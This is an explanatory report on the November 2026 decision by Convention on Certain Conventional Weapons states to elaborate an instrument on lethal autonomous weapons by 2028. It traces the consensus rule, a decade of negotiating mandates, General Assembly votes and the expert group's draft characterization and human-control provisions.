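# The November 2026 UN decision to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028

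## The convention, its consensus rule and the weapons at issue

In the early hours of Saturday 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. These are, broadly, weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The states left open whether the instrument will be legally binding, which was the main point of dispute. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an agency report from the conference, said around 100 countries wanted binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. The majority could not secure a commitment to binding rules because the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

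### A framework treaty and its protocols

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva on 10 October 1980. "Conventional" means not nuclear, chemical or biological. The main treaty covers matters such as when the rules apply and how a state joins or leaves. The rules on particular weapons are in separate agreements annexed to it, called protocols. Louise Doswald-Beck, who was deputy head of the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) when the first new protocol appeared, pointed out in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that this structure lets states add protocols as new weapons come along.

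The convention now has five protocols. The three from 1980 cover weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. A fourth, on blinding lasers, followed in 1995. The fifth, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, dates from 28 November 2003, according to the ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a guide for governments considering joining. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, and the first in 25 years if it were adopted in 2028.

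Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state must consent to at least two protocols when it joins and may add others at any time. Each protocol binds only the states that have consented to it. If a war also involves a state that has not consented, the others remain bound towards one another, but they owe that state nothing under the protocol unless it both declares that it accepts the rules and applies them.

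Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like to cite one of the convention's protocols, the ban on blinding lasers. The first Review Conference adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995, before any army had used such a weapon in battle. It forbids states to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. According to an account reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, this was only the second time states had banned a means of warfare before its use on the battlefield, after exploding bullets in 1868. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties.

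The laser ban is also narrow. Armies may keep lasers for range-finding and aiming, provided they take feasible precautions against blinding people with them. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the protocol does not stop states from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and has no inspections or sanctions. The conference's other main task was to strengthen the protocol on landmines. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that delegates did not agree on this in Vienna and needed until May 1996. The consensus system quickly banned a weapon nobody yet depended on, but struggled to tighten the rules on one that many armies already stocked. Autonomous weapons look more like landmines in this respect. The ICRC's June 2026 appeal for a new protocol, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, cites the laser ban as proof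 that early action works, but also describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

### Who decides, and how one objection stops a decision

The Review Conference is the CCW's main conference, normally held every five years. It reviews how the treaty is working and can adopt amendments or new protocols. The November 2026 meeting was the seventh, and the next is due in 2031.

Between Review Conferences the states parties hold an annual meeting, usually of two or three days. Much of its business is administrative. In 2025, three of the regional groups whose turn it might have been to supply a chair could not at first find a candidate. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of that meeting records that Uganda's ambassador eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and have no general debate. But the annual meeting can also take decisions of substance.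 The 2023 meeting gave the experts their previous task. The Review Conference of December 2001 set experts to work on explosive remnants of war, and the states parties adopted the resulting protocol at their 2003 annual meeting, less than two years later, without waiting for the next Review Conference. That timetable is a precedent for those hoping for a protocol in 2028.

The Group of Governmental Experts does the drafting. Its members are mostly diplomats and officials who speak for their governments, so "experts" is slightly misleading. Every state party may take part. Non-party states, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the group's work. The group has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and meets for ten days a year. It writes a report but cannot make law, and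 the annual meeting or the Review Conference decides what to do with the report.

All of these bodies work by consensus, meaning that they adopt a text only if no state party formally objects. The 1980 treaty contains no such rule. Article 8 provides only that a conference "may agree" on additional protocols and does not specify how many states must agree. Consensus began as a habit and became firmly established. When the Second Review Conference adopted its rules of procedure in 2001, its president, Les Luck of Australia, read out a statement that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the statement. The states wrote the rule explicitly into the expert group's mandate (the decision that sets out what the group must produce, by when and how).

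In practice, a chair presents a draft and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the draft is adopted. This is a weaker test than unanimity, since a delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, and many do. But a single delegation that objects can block a text, however many states support it, so the bargaining moves towards whatever the most reluctant state will tolerate. In November several states objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", as its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The rule covers procedure as well as substance, and the conference never adopted its agenda.

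The disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly includes much the same governments as the CCW, but it decides by vote and gets different results. On 29 October 2026 it called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The five could not block the call in New York, but any of them that is a party to the CCW could have blocked the same wording in Geneva, where the convention works by consensus.

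Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and wants a treaty, had warned of this a month earlier. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) predicted that the United States and Russia would hold out for a form of consensus that gave each of them a "de facto veto". A protocol binds only the states that join it, so neither country needs a veto to avoid being bound. The most likely reason to want one anyway is that a protocol also affects states that stay out. Allies that join may refuse to operate certain weapons alongside a state that has not, and other governments start to judge states by the new rules.

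There is still a serious case for consensus. The preamble of the 1980 treaty stresses the value of having the "militarily significant States" join, and Japan made a similar argument to the UN in 2024, saying that rules on these weapons will work only if the countries with the technology help write them. A treaty that the main producers reject could fail to cover the weapons that matter most. Most of the quarrels over the CCW stem from disagreement about whether a veto brings those producers in or just lets them delay everyone else.

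### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's plain description is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person still switches it on or launches it. What that person does not do is choose the particular target, or the exact moment and place of the strike. (The expert group has a longer formal characterization, which leaves out cases where a person sets both the specific target and the timing.)

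Autonomous weapons predate the current interest in AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, was first deployed in 1980, the year the CCW was adopted. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, its radar tracks incoming objects, its computer identifies threats by their speed and course, and the gun fires. The sequence takes seconds and doesn't wait for a sailor to approve each shot, because that would be too slow to stop a missile.

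The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, something between a drone and a missile. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles while its sensor searches for certain types of radar signal. When it detects one, it dives on the transmitter and explodes. The soldiers know what kind of thing it will hit and roughly where, but not which radar, when, or who will be standing next to it. The dispute is mostly about this uncertainty, which is much greater for the Harpy than for the Phalanx, because the Phalanx fires from a known ship at objects that are almost always weapons.

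Neither needs machine learning, but AI widens the range of possible targets. A system that can recognise vehicles or people from a camera image can search for far more than radars and missiles, and can do so where civilians are common. AI also makes a system's behaviour harder to foresee, as the ICRC stresses.

Most military drones are not autonomous weapons in this sense. A remote pilot, who may be thousands of kilometres away, watches the video, picks the target and fires. Software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon either, because a person decides whether to attack and a separate weapon carries out the attack. Public debate often confuses the three. After the November decision, for example, the head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", which covers a lot of software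 that only makes recommendations.

The distinction between autonomous and human-controlled weapons is real but not always clear. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each of a machine's suggestions, without checking them, may have less control over what happens than the crew of a Phalanx. A drone that a pilot now flies by remote control may need only new software to finish an attack on its own.

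### The law the dispute turns on

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. The expert group agreed in 2017 that it applies fully to autonomous weapons, and no camp in Geneva disputes this. The camps disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. The main rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which is separate from the CCW's protocols. They are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the 1977 protocol.

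The first rule is distinction, which requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A sensor can match a shape or a signal, but whether someone is a lawful target often depends on context. For example, a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded must not be attacked, but may look much like any other soldier on camera.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this, so a commander has to judge each attack individually. That is difficult when the weapon will determine the time and place of the strike hours after launch, because a street that was empty at launch may have filled with people.

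Those who plan or decide on attacks must also do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Calling it off requires a person monitoring the attack and a working communications link to the weapon.

Finally, the law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A system whose users cannot predict what it will strike comes close to that description. How close is disputed, because unpredictability is a matter of degree.

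All these duties fall on people and states. A machine cannot commit a war crime, and the expert group has said repeatedly that humans remain responsible. The practical worry is whether a commander can fairly be held responsible for a particular strike they could not have foreseen.

Governments that see no need for new law reply that soldiers misidentify targets too. The United States told the November conference that autonomous functions, properly used, can lower the risk to civilians. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Neither point settles much, because the United States is describing what careful use could achieve and the ICRC is describing high-technology warfare in general, in which autonomous weapons are so far only one part.

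### Two tiers, and two kinds of text

The proposal with the widest support at the CCW is the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Hardly anyone there proposes banning them all, because a full ban would include the Phalanx guns used to defend ships. The ICRC's version of the two-tier approach would prohibit weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. It would limit the types of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use for all others.

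Under these rules, the Phalanx would stay legal with little change, because it stays on its ship and shoots at missiles. The Harpy would probably stay legal too, since it attacks equipment, but its users would face limits on how long and over what area it could search. A small drone that hunts for human figures would be banned.

As that last item shows, the term "two-tier" obscures a disagreement over whether to ban more than existing law does. Existing law does not forbid a weapon merely because it selects human targets by itself, so the ICRC is asking for a new prohibition. Thöni described the coming work more cautiously, as finding out which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which can only be regulated. A government could accept that description and still hold that the first tier should list only weapons that are already illegal, in which case the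 ban would do little more than clarify existing law.

The same rules could go into a protocol or into a non-binding text, such as a political declaration or a guide to good practice. A protocol legally binds each state that joins. It becomes part of the CCW for that state, which must spread knowledge of it and, in particular, include it in military training. A state can leave with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A government that ignores a non-binding text can expect criticism but breaks no law. But such a text needs no ratification, states can revise it as the technology changes, and governments that would never join a protocol may sign up to it.

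The practical difference between the two can be smaller than campaigners suggest. The laser protocol, for example, does not provide for inspections. States still spent the week in Geneva arguing over that difference, and the word they settled on, "instrument", covers both.

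## Ten years of talks before there was a text, 2013 to 2023

The November 2026 dispute was over the wording of a mandate, as were most of the earlier ones. Whenever the mandate came up for renewal, governments that wanted a treaty pushed for a more definite end product, and those that did not tried to keep the mandate open-ended.

| Decision | What states asked for |
|---|---|
| November 2013, annual meeting | A four-day informal meeting to "discuss the questions" |
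| December 2016, Fifth Review Conference | A formal expert group, to meet for ten days and write a report |
| November 2019, annual meeting | Agreed recommendations on the options, within two years |
| December 2021, Sixth Review Conference | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2022, annual meeting | The same, but "intensify" the consideration |
| November 2023, annual meeting | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
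| November 2026, Seventh Review Conference | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

None of them contains the word "negotiate." Treaty supporters came closest to getting it included in late 2021, when a chair put it in a draft, but it was removed before the week ended.

### From informal talks to an expert group

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Campaigners then pressed the CCW's members to take up the subject, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. On 11 November the French ambassador chairing that year's annual meeting proposed three days of informal talks among experts. On 15 November the states parties agreed to hold the talks and extended them to four days.

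Few states withheld support for the proposal, because it committed them to nothing. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) lists China, India, Israel and the United States among the supporters. States bargained over a few words. India secured wording that kept the talks "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, without success. "Emerging technologies" is still in the expert group's official name. The phrase suits countries that already have systems like the Phalanx or the Harpy, because it directs the talks towards future weapons.

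At the first informal meeting, in May 2014, many delegations took an interest in "meaningful human control", an idea that campaigners were already promoting. Reaching Critical Will (2014), the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, called it the main point of common ground. That overstated the agreement, because the chair's report also recorded that some delegations thought the concept needed more study. The other lasting disagreement, also present at the meeting, was over whether existing law was enough. Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former US official who spoke there, said many states considered it a robust framework, while Heyns argued that new legal concepts would be necessary.

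More informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. States allowed the experts at the last meeting to agree on recommendations by consensus, according to the mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Fifth Review Conference built on those recommendations when it created the expert group in December 2016.

The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records the decision. The group would meet for ten days in 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, and report to that year's annual meeting. States did not specify what the report should lead to. They planned the first session for April if the finances were in order by 1 March, and for August if not. Neither session took place. The group met for only five days that year, in November, four years after states had first agreed to talk.

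### The eleven guiding principles

The group's first notable product was a list of principles. The experts drew up ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the annual meeting of November 2019 adopted all eleven. Three of them still matter. Two are the familiar points that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The third, added in 2019, is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use complies with the law.

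That last principle is a precursor of the provisions on human judgement and control in the experts' later draft, but it is weak, and its wording was a step back from "meaningful human control". "Interaction" could mean a person approving each strike, or an engineer setting limits on the software long before the weapon reaches the battlefield. The experts acknowledged this in their 2019 report, which allows human responsibility to take various forms across a weapon's life cycle.

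None of the eleven principles creates a new legal duty, so governments that thought existing law was enough could accept them all, while those that wanted a treaty could call them a foundation for one. France and Germany presented the principles outside the CCW as a "political declaration". Article 36 (2019), a campaign group that works on weapons law, pointed out this relabelling, which made a year's work that had produced one extra paragraph look more like an outcome.

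The principles also did not narrow the choice of what to do next. In 2018 the experts had set out four options: a treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of human control and existing law, or no new legal measures. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists much the same options.

### The failed push for negotiations in 2021

The November 2019 meeting also gave the group two years to agree on recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference. As that deadline approached, the chair, Ambassador Pecsteen of Belgium, pressed the group for a decision. According to Reaching Critical Will (2021), his draft report took the two-tier approach and recommended both a political declaration and a 2022 mandate for the group to "negotiate an instrument".

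The experts discussed the draft until 8 December, and its substance was removed on the last day. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blames a small group of states "including the US, UK, India and Russia". The report sent to the Review Conference contained no recommendation on a future mandate.

The conference opened five days later and did no better. Its committee on the subject produced a compromise text that omitted negotiations. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, reported from the room that nearly every delegation that took the floor regretted this. Austria was the bluntest: "The logic of something being better than nothing is not very convincing". The United States answered that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that multilateral work means recognising differences and continuing until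 there is consensus. That is a fair description of how the CCW works, though it is easier to accept for a state that gains from delay, as the United States does.

Acheson and Stop Killer Robots are campaigners, but press reports broadly support their account of which states resisted a treaty. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) cites people following the talks, who said Russia, India and the United States were among those doubting the need for one. Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022) adds that Russia and the United States were offering a "code of conduct" instead. There is less public evidence that Britain resisted a treaty.

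On 17 December the conference gave the group ten more days, in 2022, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2026 mandate combines "elaborate", which the reluctant states accepted in 2021, with "an instrument", which comes from Pecsteen's rejected draft, so after five years treaty supporters got half of the phrase they had asked for.

At the end of the conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they would consider a route outside the CCW, an option Austria and Brazil had deliberately left open in 2013.

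The group met in March 2022 but did not adopt an agenda until 25 July, the first day of its second session. By then, eleven governments, mostly Latin American, had submitted a draft Protocol VI, and the United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, had submitted a paper on principles and good practices. The group's report was a few pages long and recommended that the group continue. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty, partly because it worked by consensus and had no deadline.

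### The 2023 mandate

The experts made more headway in 2023. Their report that year outlined restrictions: states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration and scope of its operations, train the people who use it, and not deploy a system that cannot comply with the law. In November the annual meeting gave the experts a more concrete task, which the United Nations report of the meeting sets out in full.

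The group was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts of a possible agreement, such as a description of the weapons or a list of prohibitions, but not a complete text. This was the first mandate to mention "an instrument", which was a gain for those who wanted a treaty. But "without prejudging its nature" meant that participants could help draft the elements without agreeing that they would become law.

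The states hedged the task further by allowing the group to formulate "other possible measures" besides the elements. They also told it to take account of the CCW's existing protocols, which pleased states that wanted a sixth protocol, and of "other options", which pleased the rest.

The group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026 and was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". It met for ten days a year and used all three years, or thirty days of formal meetings, to work on the drafts known as the rolling text. States had decided that the chair would come from the Eastern European group, but Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands became chair.

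Leaving the nature of the instrument open let the United States and Austria work on the same paragraphs, but it also made every agreement on those paragraphs provisional. A government may accept a sentence as advice but refuse it as a legal duty, and the experts could not find out whether governments would do so until someone decided what kind of instrument the elements were for. The 2023 mandate left that decision to the Review Conference, which led to the argument of November 2026.

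### Pressure from New York

In July 2023, a few months before states agreed on that year's mandate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set them a more demanding target. His policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* urged them to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. A Secretary-General cannot make states negotiate, and they missed the date. But the target gave campaigners a deadline to organise around, in the same year as the Review Conference.

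That December, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), in which it asked Guterres to collect governments' views and write a report. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The UN General Assembly roll call shows that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The United States voted in favour, and China and Israel abstained.

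A year later the majority grew to 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the United States again voted in favour. The new resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), set up two days of open consultations in New York in 2025, where states outside the CCW could take part on equal terms.

Although the total yes vote rose in 2024, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained after voting yes in 2023, according to the UN General Assembly roll call. They may have disliked opening a second venue beside the CCW. They are also all on or near Russia's western border, and may not have wanted limits on weapons they could need. The first explanation is simpler and better fits the 2025 vote, when the resolution scheduled no new consultations and only Poland among the six abstained.

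The third vote, on 1 December 2025, was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the six as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had changed administrations since the previous vote, and it now opposed a text that was milder than it might have been. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the CCW's members only to work towards completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations". It also softened the account of Guterres's position, noting his calls to "commence" negotiations on a binding instrument, whereas in 2024 the Assembly had noted his calls to "urgently conclude" them.

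These votes were not binding, and they confirmed what was already fairly clear, that a large majority of states wanted rules of some kind. In the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision, the shifts among reluctant states mattered more than the totals. India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed nor abstained on the third. The United States went from voting yes to voting no. When the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations in October 2026, its members already knew roughly which states would object.

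### The annual meeting of November 2025

After difficulty finding a chair, states cut the CCW's annual meeting, held a year before the Review Conference, from three days to one. It lasted 31 minutes, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025), though states might have used it to prepare for the argument at the Review Conference.

In 2023 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, gave up its turn to supply the chair, and the parties could not agree to confirm their rules of procedure. Varella describes states that used procedural objections to stop debate, for instance by blocking observers or insisting that a meeting stay informal. Few ambassadors would volunteer to chair such meetings. The Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate a president for the 2026 Review Conference, and the meeting passed the task to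 the Non-Aligned Movement. The eventual president was Swiss, from neither group.

The meeting lasted only 31 minutes, but the experts already had their mandate, and there was enough time to set the dates of their 2026 sessions and of the Review Conference. States did lose a chance to argue in public about what should follow. In September Brazil had read out a statement for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. By November the statement had the support of 44 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. They submitted it to the annual meeting as a working paper, but the agenda included no general debate, so no state had to respond to it.

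## The experts' draft text, 2024 to September 2026

On Friday 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted the report that contains the basic material for the new instrument (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Its main part is a set of paragraphs known as the elements, which start at paragraph 25. They describe the weapons, then cover legal limits, human control, testing and responsibility. The Review Conference endorsed the elements in November, but they are not binding. As late as July the group was considering a longer and stricter version, and the differences between the two versions are the best guide to what the group could not agree on.

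### From boxes to a final report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. He noted in his briefing on its work, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that the experts had never had a three-year mandate before. He collected proposals at the first session of 2024 and put forward a single text merging them at the second.

He kept revising this draft, known as the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists partial revisions on 5 and 6 March 2025, a complete one in May, and two more revisions of the opening part in September. The drafts were divided into numbered boxes, one for each subject. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that the technical debates at the September 2025 session were about how to describe the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment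 and control" meant.

The 18 December 2025 version of the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) opens with the caveat that no part has consensus until the whole text does. A government could therefore tolerate a sentence for two years and still reject it in the last week of negotiations.

On 5 June 2026 In den Bosch issued a cleaned-up version without boxes, and on 7 July he circulated it as the group's draft final report. In August he made further suggestions and held three rounds of informal consultations on them. When the last session opened on 31 August, he went through this timetable and told delegates they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). (The transcripts are machine-made and sometimes turn "lethal force" into "little force", so their exact wording may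 be wrong.) Many governments were content to leave the text as it was. Brazil, speaking for a large group of states, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, called the June text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the text under discussion.

Some paragraph numbers changed between drafts. The measures on human control were in paragraph 36 of the July draft, paragraph 38 of In den Bosch's August suggestions, and paragraph 37 of the draft of 3 September. Comments from August, including the ICRC's, use the July numbers, so their numbering differs from the adopted report's. The description of the weapons stayed in paragraph 25 from July onwards.

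### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes and analyzes the adopted description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Under this description, a lethal autonomous weapons system consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without an operator intervening.

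AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported this as a text "defining" the weapons, but the experts deliberately called it a characterization. Pakistan explained the difference on 31 August, saying that the paragraph identifies what the other paragraphs are about and does not itself prohibit or permit anything.

**"Operating together"** was a late addition. The December and June drafts had used "functionally integrated", which the United States said did not work for it. Russia would accept other wording that still covered systems whose parts are in different places, with the launcher in one unit and the targeting equipment in another. In den Bosch switched to "operate together" that afternoon and said it conveyed the same meaning, according to the United Nations transcript. Sari disputes that the two phrases mean the same thing, and the disagreement matters most for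 networks.

The draft text kept the words **"capable of"**, although China wanted a design test that would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China was worried about equipment such as a device for marking targets, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch replied that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. He was right to resist, since a design test would let a government escape the rules by describing a weapon as something else. The drawback of a capability test is that it also covers equipment that nobody plans to use as a weapon.

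**"Identifying, selecting, and engaging"** are cumulative requirements. Italy said the system must perform all three functions by itself. A drone that finds and tracks vehicles but waits for a person to choose one is outside the description. The system need not use artificial intelligence, as Chile pointed out, so the Phalanx could qualify. Czechia did not want the paragraph to cover air and missile defences automatically. The drafts addressed such concerns by allowing states to exclude particular types of system later.

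"Loss of life" was the most disputed phrase on 31 August. The United States and Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality, and Russia argued that the group's mandate was about lethal systems. Panama, Cuba and Austria replied that "lethal force" has no settled meaning in humanitarian law. Panama added that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death. Despite these objections, in den Bosch proposed "loss of life" and told Panama bluntly that he needed it to get consensus. He advised against describing the result, because nobody knows until afterwards whether a weapon has killed.

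The adopted wording still describes the result. This probably matters less than the argument over it suggests, because the test is what a system can do. A munition that can kill a radar crew meets the description even if it hits a radar with nobody near it, but a device that can only damage equipment does not.

**"Without intervention by a human being operating the system"** refers to the person operating the system at the time. People design and program every system, but the drafts said explicitly that this does not take a system outside the description, and neither does drawing up a list of potential targets. Cameroon explained that human programming does not show that anyone has meaningful control at the moment force is used.

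By the summer of 2026 the draft excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This exclusion was not in the December text. Turkey insisted on keeping it in full. Ireland, backing a concern that Brazil had raised, called it a loophole. An operator may assess the target correctly at launch, but that assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

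In den Bosch therefore added a reference to the "moment of engagement" to address weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Britain objected that nobody fixes exactly when a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided weapon strikes, and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore made the same objection about missiles and torpedoes. The resulting exclusion covers cases where a person sets both the specific target and the timing.

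### A munition that searches an area

This exclusion matters a great deal for loitering weapons such as the Harpy. In a statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States observed that the same loitering weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. American practice treats it as semi-autonomous if the operator picks a particular tank, and as autonomous if the operator fires it to circle over an area and find tanks on its own.

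The answers under paragraph 25 are the same for both uses. In the first, a person has chosen the tank and the approximate time. In the second, the crew knows only that the weapon will hit a tank somewhere in the area during the hours its fuel lasts.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the crew has seen six tanks on a road and orders the munition to attack that column. The six are plausibly a specific group, so the exclusion applies. Now suppose the order is to attack the tanks in a certain valley, and nobody has counted them. Pakistan warned that armies normally define groups by characteristics. If "tanks in this valley" is a specific group, the description no longer covers a munition released against a category of objects over a wide area. Pakistan called that munition the "paradigm case", the kind of weapon that had led states to start the talks.

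The ICRC raised the same problem and suggested "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to identify each object in the group. In den Bosch refused, saying that the word "group" adds nothing if each object has to be specific. That is true, but it is also why the ICRC's wording was clearer. Russia rejected the ICRC's version too, while Mexico and Austria were content to drop the reference to groups altogether.

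Timing is also hard to classify when a crew selects one particular radar that is switched off and the munition circles for five hours until the radar transmits. The target is specific, but nobody has set the time of the strike, so a strict reading of the description covers the system. A very strict reading would also cover many ordinary guided missiles, as Britain and Singapore feared. The circling munition would be excluded under a looser reading that required the crew to set only a rough window of time.

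The same aircraft can therefore fit the description on one mission and not on the next. This is tolerable for rules about use, which a commander applies to a particular attack. It is harder for a buyer who must decide before purchase whether the weapon is autonomous, because the answer depends on orders that nobody has given yet.

### A network whose parts change roles

The description is even harder to apply when there is no single weapon to examine. Suppose an army connects radars, camera drones, a computer that classifies what they detect, and several missile batteries. At noon a drone finds a vehicle, the computer classifies it as a rocket launcher, and the northern battery fires without waiting for an operator. Ten minutes later a radar detects a target, the drone confirms it, and the southern battery fires.

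On Sari's reading, each of these combinations could be a lethal autonomous weapons system, and it may not be possible to tell in advance which will form. The older phrase, "functionally integrated", limited this somewhat by suggesting that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The data are useful, but the battery can fire without them, so the station would not have counted as part of the system. Under the phrase "operating together", it is less clear that the station would be excluded.

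"Capable of" widens the description further. Read literally, it might cover a sensor merely because the sensor could contribute to an autonomous attack, even if it never does. This affects what states must assess under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Governments usually do this through an internal legal review. If a camera drone or a piece of classification software is part of a weapon system, it may need a review even though it is not itself a weapon. Sari's EJIL: Talk! post leaves open whether the experts intended this.

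Some states clearly did not intend the text to cover decision-support systems that feed information to a weapon. Australia said on 31 August that this was not the aim. But the wording suggests otherwise, and a remark in a meeting does not settle what a text means. Since states carry out these reviews themselves, a government that finds the broad reading inconvenient will probably adopt the narrow one. The ambiguity would matter more in a binding instrument, where two parties could disagree over whether one of them had skipped a required review.

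On the day of adoption, In den Bosch tried to reduce the uncertainty with an interpretive statement on the characterization. Colombia and Ireland said the following week that future work should take the statement into account.

### Control, testing and responsibility

Most of the remaining elements concern what people must do to stay in charge of these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the last session, lists the July draft's main requirements for human control. A responsible chain of command would oversee the system so that a person could assess whether an attack was lawful and ethically acceptable. Users would limit the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks. Only a person could change the target and mission parameters, and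 users would have to be able to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

In practice, the limits on time and area do much to make a weapon's effects predictable. A commander can predict reasonably well the effects of a munition sent over an empty firing range for ten minutes, but not those of one that will spend a day above a town. The deactivation requirement covers cases in which the prediction fails, and the December text allowed states to meet it with a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

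The adopted report keeps the general requirement and some of the measures. A week later, Norway complained that the report listed only some of the measures relevant to human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. Norway, Ireland and France each named provisions that had been dropped. None mentioned the limits on target, time and area or the power to deactivate, which suggests that those survived in some form.

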